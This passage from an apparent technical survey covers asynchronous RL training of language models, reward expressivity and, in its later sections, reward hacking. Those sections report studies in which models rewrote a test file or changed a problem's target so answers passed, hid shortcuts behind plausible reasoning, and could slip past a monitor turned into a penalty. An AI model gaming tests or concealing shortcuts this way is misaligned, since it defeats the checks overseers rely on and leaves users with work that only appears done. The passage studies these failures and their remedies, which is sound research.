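Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Stable Asynchrony* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with answers up to 10 updates old, capping each answer's weight at 8. The effective sample size collapsed first. The current policy then moved rapidly away from the one generating answers, and accuracy fell sharply.

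Their method, VCPO, reduces the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size, so the model takes smaller steps when a few answers dominate the batch. It also chooses the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted update:

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability. Answers with large weights and large gradients therefore influence the baseline most. In the table, "asynchronous" means training with VCPO on answers that are up to 10 updates old, or 2 for the AIME run, in which the model also used tools.

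| Test | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, asynchronous | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

Training remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old, although delays beyond 10 brought no further gain in speed.

How far the policy has moved since the model wrote an answer matters more than how many updates have passed, and that distance also depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models with GRPO and copied the new weights to the answer generator every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Runs were stable when the copying interval multiplied by the learning rate was $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times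 10^{-6}$ or more.

Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A long period of rising reward is therefore weak evidence that a run is safe. Lowering the learning rate past the boundary between collapse and stability had a much larger effect. With copies every 32 updates, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, but remained stable for about 1,400 updates at $8 \times 10^{-8}$. The researchers could date a collapse only to the nearest copy, so the doubling may be less exact than reported.

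Old answers can make training less effective even when it doesn't collapse. *BAPO* (2025) reports that entropy falls faster under GRPO as the answers get older, which reduces exploration. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising the number of updates per batch of answers from 4 to 16 lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base under all three algorithms tested. But 80 to 95 percent of the tokens still passed a test for being effectively on-policy, so most of each old answer remained usable.

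*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the damage to a small group of tokens. GRPO normally limits updates once a token's probability ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. With very old answers, this limit discards much of the useful data, and widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored strong early learning. The later collapse began with tokens that were already unlikely under the current policy but still had a negative advantage. Marek and Ryabinin found a similar instability when training on a fixed set of wrong answers, which also keeps lowering the probability of choices that are already very unlikely.

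Correcting the weights still leaves an error in the advantages. Suppose the old policy could finish an answer correctly from a good intermediate step 30 percent of the time, and the current policy succeeds 80 percent of the time. Even if a token's weight is right, its advantage still reflects how the old policy finished the answer. *COPC* (2026) corrects both the weights and the advantages. Its gains persisted with answers 64 updates old, and training was 1.7 times as fast as with synchronous PPO.

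### When two programs disagree

Even when the current model generated the answers, the text generator and the trainer can compute different probabilities for them, because they may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to rounding in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.0010 in FP16, an older 16-bit format with a narrower range. Switching to FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable with several algorithms and model families.

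*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of rounding by comparing a standard text generator with one whose probabilities matched the trainer's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, using each batch for only one update so that old answers could not affect the results. With the standard generator, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on contest problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact generator, both kept improving, reaching 0.753 and 0.534.

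Marek and Ryabinin explain how such small errors can build up. Let $p$ be the trainer's probabilities, $q$ the generator's, and $s = \nabla_\theta \ln p$ the direction that makes a sampled token more probable. At a given point in an answer, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \operatorname{Cov}_q(R, s).$$

The covariance reflects which tokens led to reward. The other term, called drift, is zero when $p$ and $q$ match. When they differ, drift pulls the trainer towards the generator whenever the expected reward is positive.

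Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives a word a probability of 0.50, but the generator's rounding makes it 0.51. The average update raises the word's logit in proportion to the 0.01 difference. The system then copies the new weights to the generator, whose rounding again makes the word slightly too likely, so the next update raises the logit again. In supervised training on a fixed set of answers, the target doesn't change, so the updates can stop once the model matches it.

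Subtracting a group's average reward reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive partway through an answer that is going well and negative after a mistake. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ from each token's direction. They can calculate it almost exactly from the generator's 128 most probable tokens, without the extreme weights of importance sampling. When they made the generator's arithmetic coarser in tests with models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, this correction matched or beat methods based on importance sampling. However, a mismatch doesn't always cause a collapse. With a mild one, the 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 800 steps with no correction.

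A few tokens can cause most of the harm even when the generator and trainer disagree very little on average. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes collapses that often began with a single token, to which the generator assigned a probability above 0.4 and the trainer as little as 0.01. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two probabilities differed by only about 0.001.

Such outliers are more common in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. A rounding difference can make the two programs choose different experts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a trained mixture-of-experts model. Exact importance weights for each token would have made the noise term in the paper's error bound more than 20 times as large as it was without weights.

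They also found that a fixed cap on the weights falls mainly on tokens the model is unsure about. If $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the trainer's odds for a token divided by the generator's, the token's weight is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

When the programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of 2, the weight is 1.8 if the token's probability is 0.2 but only 1.01 if it is 0.99. A fixed cap of 1.5 would change only the first weight, although the programs disagree equally about both tokens. Yu and colleagues use a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, which treats equal disagreements alike. On all three mixture-of-experts models, their method had the highest average score of those they tested.

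Researchers disagree about whether rounding is the root of the problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes during training, and keeps it at a safe level by repeatedly halving the learning rate. Huang and colleagues found that FP16 delayed collapse when the answers were old but did not prevent it. This would be expected if rounding and an outdated policy separately cause the two programs to differ, since finer rounding doesn't update the policy.

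Importance weights also don't correct for the fact that training improves the policy as the trainer computes it, while users receive answers from the generator, which rounds differently. In the first ten steps of one run with the standard generator, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantages, compared with none when the generator matched the trainer exactly. An exact match requires both programs to do their arithmetic in the same fixed order, which slows generation.

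## Whether one number can state the goal

Every method so far has aimed to maximise reward, on the assumption that the behaviour with the highest reward is the one people want. This assumption can fail because no reward function ranks behaviours as the designer would, or because one does but the designer uses another. Mathematicians can determine fairly exactly when a suitable reward function exists, but using an unsuitable one when a suitable one exists causes more trouble in practice.

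### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals satisfy it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences also have to cover gambles, such as a 70 percent chance of one history and a 30 percent chance of another.

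A reward can represent such preferences only if they meet five conditions, or axioms. The first four come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Justice and mercy both matter, but the designer can't compare them |
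| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change which is better | A limit on average risk |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priority for safety |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | "Choose differently the second time" |

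The first four axioms guarantee that each history has a utility $u$, and that average utility ranks the gambles correctly. The designer could then pay the agent the change in utility after every step. But that change may depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. The fifth axiom closes this gap. For a step $t$ followed by a history $h$, it gives

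$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the same relation that links one return to the next, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms, so the hypothesis holds only for some goals. They argue that experiments in which people choose inconsistently don't refute the hypothesis, because people can have a consistent goal and still pursue it badly.

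A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies, much as two different sentences can describe the same event.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose a designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that sometimes no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one, even in an environment with only two states.

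Suppose the robot passes two junctions in every episode and turns left (L) or right (R) at each. The designer accepts any policy that turns in different directions at the two junctions and rejects any that turns the same way twice. Let $r_1(a)$ be the reward for turn $a$ at the first junction and $r_2(b)$ the reward for turn $b$ at the second. The return is

$$G(a,b) = r_1(a) + \gamma\, r_2(b).$$

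Adding up the returns of the two acceptable policies gives

$$G(L,R) + G(R,L) = r_1(L) + r_1(R) + \gamma\,[\,r_2(L) + r_2(R)\,] = G(L,L) + G(R,R).$$

If both acceptable policies, (L,R) and (R,L), earned more than both unacceptable ones, (L,L) and (R,R), the returns of the acceptable pair would have a larger sum. The two sums are equal whatever the rewards are, so no Markov reward expresses the task. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for turning left first and 1 for turning right second gives (L,R) a return of 1.9. But (R,L) gets 0, which is less than the 1 that (L,L) gets and the 0.9 that (R,R) gets.

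Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the rule for how states follow one another doesn't help either. If a policy isn't optimal, then by a standard result, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good everywhere. Here, changing one turn of an acceptable policy always produces an unacceptable one. So if either acceptable policy isn't optimal, some unacceptable policy does at least as well. If both are optimal, then both turns are optimal at both junctions, so all four policies tie.

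The example breaks the fifth axiom. The designer prefers a right turn after a left one and a left turn after a right one. A discount can shrink a preference between two continuations but can't reverse it.

Such tasks are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and more sets lacked one when the policies within a set differed more from one another. A natural example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the designer accepts any of the four directions.

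The researchers also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. However, its answer depends on the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to choose a suitable one.

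### How memory repairs it

A scalar reward can express the two-junction task if the state records the first turn. The second junction then counts as two states, "arrived after a left" and "arrived after a right". The designer gives a reward of 1 for turning right after a left or left after a right, and 0 everywhere else. Both acceptable policies now have a return of 0.9, and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0.

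Memory was also the remedy for look-alike corridors, but there the robot couldn't tell where it was. Here it can see everything that affects its movements, and only the reward depends on the past. The designer could therefore record the first turn and use it to score the second. A robot without memory could then still learn an acceptable policy from complete returns, although to the robot the reward at the second junction would seem to vary for no reason.

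Storing one turn takes little memory. Some goals depend on much more of the history, and 20 choices between two options can produce more than a million different histories. Often a summary of the history is enough. For example, to "always move in the same direction", an agent needs to remember only its first move.

A running total serves the same purpose when the designer dislikes risk. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward makes the total 1 every time, for a score of 1. The best choice depends on the first reward, so the state has to include it. Abel and Ho point to 2025 work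 by Ávila Pires and colleagues that uses an added "stock" of this kind for goals such as keeping a total within a range.

### Several numbers instead of one

Memory doesn't help with every exception in the table of axioms. Another approach is to give the agent a vector reward, with one number for each objective. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) formally defines both the reward $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ and the value of a policy as vectors with $m$ components.

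Someone still has to decide how to compare two vectors. The simplest rule multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results, which turns the vector back into a scalar. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies, with scores for speed and quietness of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If speed has weight $w$ and quietness $1-w$, the first two policies score $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, so one of them always scores at least 5. The balanced policy scores 4 at every weight, so this rule never selects it, although a designer who wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible would.

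Whether this matters depends on whether the designer wants balance on average or every day. A robot that tosses a coin each day to choose between the first two policies averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) over many days, but on any one day it is either slow or noisy. If every day has to be balanced, a scalar reward can express that too. The robot keeps two running totals, one for each objective, and its reward at the end of the day is the smaller total.

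An absolute priority is harder to put into one number. Suppose no number of parcels can justify any added risk of injury. A penalty of 1,000 per injury doesn't express this, because the robot would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of injury, an expected penalty of 0.1, to deliver one more parcel worth 1. A larger penalty only lowers the risk it will accept. In a small problem with a fixed list of policies, a large enough penalty selects the right one, but no finite penalty works for every gamble.

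This goal breaks the continuity axiom. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without continuity, utilities become vectors that are compared by their first component and then, if those are equal, by the next. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this to Markov decision processes and identified a simple condition under which preferences need a two-part reward. Optimal policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have with scalar rewards.

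Constraints, the usual way to write safety limits, don't preserve those properties. Suppose a fast route delivers 10 parcels a day with 2 units of risk, a slow route delivers 4 with none, and the average risk must not exceed 1. The best policy takes the fast route half the time and delivers 7 parcels a day on average. If the reward is instead parcels minus a penalty per unit of risk, the fast route is best every day when the penalty is below 3, and the slow route is when it is above 3. At exactly 3, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 4, including the mixtures that break the limit.

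*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains why no scalar reward can do better. The expected reward of a mixture of policies is the average of its parts, so a mixture can never be better than all of them, but a constrained goal may be best met only by random policies. The example also breaks the independence axiom. "Always slow" is better than "always fast" because "always fast" exceeds the limit. Mixing each of them equally with "always slow" reverses the preference, because the second mixture stays within the limit and delivers 7 parcels instead of 4. In practice, many training methods raise the penalty when the average risk is above the limit and lower it when the risk is below.

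Vector rewards can also express the two-junction task without memory. One component counts left turns, the other counts right turns, and a policy is acceptable if both counts are at least 1. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector reward picks out that set. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a robot that tosses a coin at each junction also averages one turn each way, but turns the same way twice in half its episodes.

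### The "Reward is enough" debate

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that pursuing a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. This is a different and bolder claim than the reward hypothesis. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social skill to protect them from thieves. DeepMind's AlphaZero, rewarded only for winning or losing, learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had programmed as separate skills. Tasks that no Markov reward can express don't refute this claim, because it requires only that some rewards produce intelligence.

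Twelve researchers replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They accept that a scalar reward may be enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, but dispute several of the other arguments.

Silver and colleagues say that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some balanced solutions and cannot express absolute priorities. They add that the scalar is the special case, since it is a vector with one component. Both points are correct about how goals can be written down, but they leave open whether an agent pursuing one reward would learn to balance several objectives, as Silver and colleagues expect.

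Vector rewards have a practical advantage when priorities change. Suppose a policy delivers 10 parcels with 4 units of risk. If each parcel adds 1 to the reward and each unit of risk subtracts 1, the total is 6. If the designer then raises the risk penalty to 3, an agent that has learned the two components separately can immediately calculate the new total, −2, while an agent that has learned only the total has to start learning again. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* points out that the state can include whatever determines the priorities, so that a scalar reward can account for the change. That works if the agent has already encountered the new priorities in training.

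The two sides also interpret biology differently. Vamplew and colleagues note that animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact, and that the value the brain assigns to food rises with hunger. They find no plausible single reward signal, since dopamine appears to track unexpected reward rather than reward in general. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas*, a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, so the obstacle is not their number but that some act as limits, such as the need to keep danger at a survivable level while gathering food.

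A forum post titled *Reward Is Not Enough* adds the example of a songbird that learns from reward both how to sing and how to spend its time. If better songs earn more reward, a bird that sings well has a reason to keep singing when it should be looking for food. Separate rewards for the two decisions would avoid this conflict. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent might develop such internal rewards by itself, as animals did through evolution, but think it is more practical to build them in.

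In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects that the hypothesis repeats the economists' picture of people as pure maximisers and overlaps with radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had already noted one difference from behaviourism, that a reinforcement learner can build and use an internal state. An idea's origin is also weak evidence about whether it is true.

The safety argument is stronger. To show that almost any reward might be enough to produce intelligence, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles, which might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses all available resources to make paperclips. They would give the agent explicit objectives for safety and ethics. These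 would protect only against harms that someone thought to include, but people could see which objectives the agent had sacrificed for others.

Silver and colleagues argue that reward is enough as an objective, not that it contains enough information to learn from efficiently. To the objection that the signal is too poor, they reply that an agent can also learn from its observations and its own value estimates. Their argument is therefore compatible with all the difficulties of learning from a scalar reward. Reinforcement learning on language models hasn't tested the conjecture, since those models acquire most of their abilities from text first.

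### When the reward is wrong

Even where a suitable reward exists, the designer may choose an unsuitable one. Abel and colleagues show a mild case on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a floor so slippery that 35 percent of moves go sideways. The designer accepts only two very cautious policies. Q-learning learned a slightly different policy with the usual reward of +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire, but it learned one of the accepted policies with a reward that their algorithm constructed.

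Researchers call the reward used in training a proxy, to distinguish it from the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

A policy-gradient update uses only the proxy reward, so it strengthens a wrong answer and a right one in the same way if both get a reward of 1. The agent can't discover the flaw by trying more actions or assigning credit more accurately, because its experience would be the same if the designer had wanted the flawed behaviour. Wrong labels cause the same problem in supervised learning, but a reinforcement learner also explores and repeats whatever scored best, so it can seek out the errors that raise its reward.

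The best-known case is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described in 2016. Players are meant to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

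Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote a classic set of small grid tasks as text. Each task has a visible reward and a hidden score for safe behaviour. Before any training on the tasks, language models often earned a high visible reward and a low hidden score. Reinforcement learning widened this gap, because the models were good enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before finding a safer one.

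### An experiment that measured both rewards

Measuring reward hacking is difficult because the true reward is usually unavailable. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can calculate it exactly. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them, using each once, to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, it could answer 2 × 3 + 7. The model writes its answer in the file that states the problem, and a second file tests the answer. The model can edit both files.

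The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the model never receives, is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. A model can therefore cheat by changing the target to 12 and answering 2 + 3 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers trained models with GRPO on 4,000 problems, using the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six improved at the real task. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 60.7 percent of problems, always by changing the target. A flawed reward therefore doesn't always lead to hacking. The model first has to produce a cheat by chance, as with any other rewarded answer.

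Training on examples of cheating can remove that obstacle. Khalifa and colleagues next trained models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, so the filter had the same flaw as the reward. About 1.2 percent of the solutions (fewer than 200) were cheats. The models hardly cheated at first, but several learned to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't cheated without the examples, reached a cheating rate of 96.3 percent, almost always by rewriting the test. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

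The share of cheats in the examples mattered more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20 percent of the time after training on the full set, but about 80 percent of the time after training on a set of 2,000 examples with only 100 cheats.

The way GRPO weights answers helps explain why cheating can take over. Suppose that, of eight answers to a problem, one solves it, one rewrites the test and six fail. The two that pass get the same weight. On a problem too hard for the model, only answers that cheat pass. The same edit to the test also works on every problem, while each correct solution works on only one. In these runs, cheating displaced real ability, and some models stopped producing correct solutions they had produced before.

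Evidence from larger models is less controlled. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same tool-use tasks and calls the result strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports hacking rates of 0.6 percent for V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero but considers the comparison only suggestive. That caution seems right, because the comparison covers only one pair of models and R1-Zero also lacks the instruction training that turned the same base model into V3.

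Reward hacking can be hard to notice by reading a model's answer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes models that take a shortcut while writing plausible reasoning that conceals it. Questions with few possible answers encourage shortcuts, since a guess at a true-or-false question earns the reward half the time. In two of the paper's reasoning tasks, training accuracy rose sharply while accuracy on a separate test stagnated or fluctuated. The researchers could see the problem from the separate test, but the model was not trained on its results.

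### Changing the reward or adding feedback

Some remedies replace or extend the reward. Others give the learner or the designer information that the reward doesn't contain.

| Remedy | Type | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check the answer against the original problem | Changes the reward | Many tasks have no exact check |
| Penalise tampering that a detector finds | Changes the reward | Undetected tampering still pays |
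| Add objectives or constraints | Changes the reward | Nobody may have thought of the relevant harm |
| Score individual steps | Changes the reward | The scorer has flaws of its own |
| Train on demonstrations or corrected answers | Adds feedback | The examples may contain cheats |
| Train on written criticism | Adds feedback | The critic may miss the flaw |
| Have people review what the agent did | Adds feedback | Review is slow, and reviewers can be deceived |

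Potential-based shaping does not help, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, even when that policy is best only because of a flaw. Making the test file read-only removes an action without changing the reward or the feedback. It would stop Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's usual cheat, but not that of the 3-billion-parameter model, which edits the problem file.

Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle that combines the two types. The agent works out good policies for many different priorities, and an overseer chooses one of those policies. People review the results regularly and after every incident. They can then choose a different policy, order more training or add an objective that nobody had foreseen.

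Reviewing an agent's behaviour provides an independent check only if the results don't affect its reward. If a designer turns a monitor's verdicts into a penalty, the agent can avoid the penalty either by behaving properly or by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't recognise, and it gets the same reward either way.
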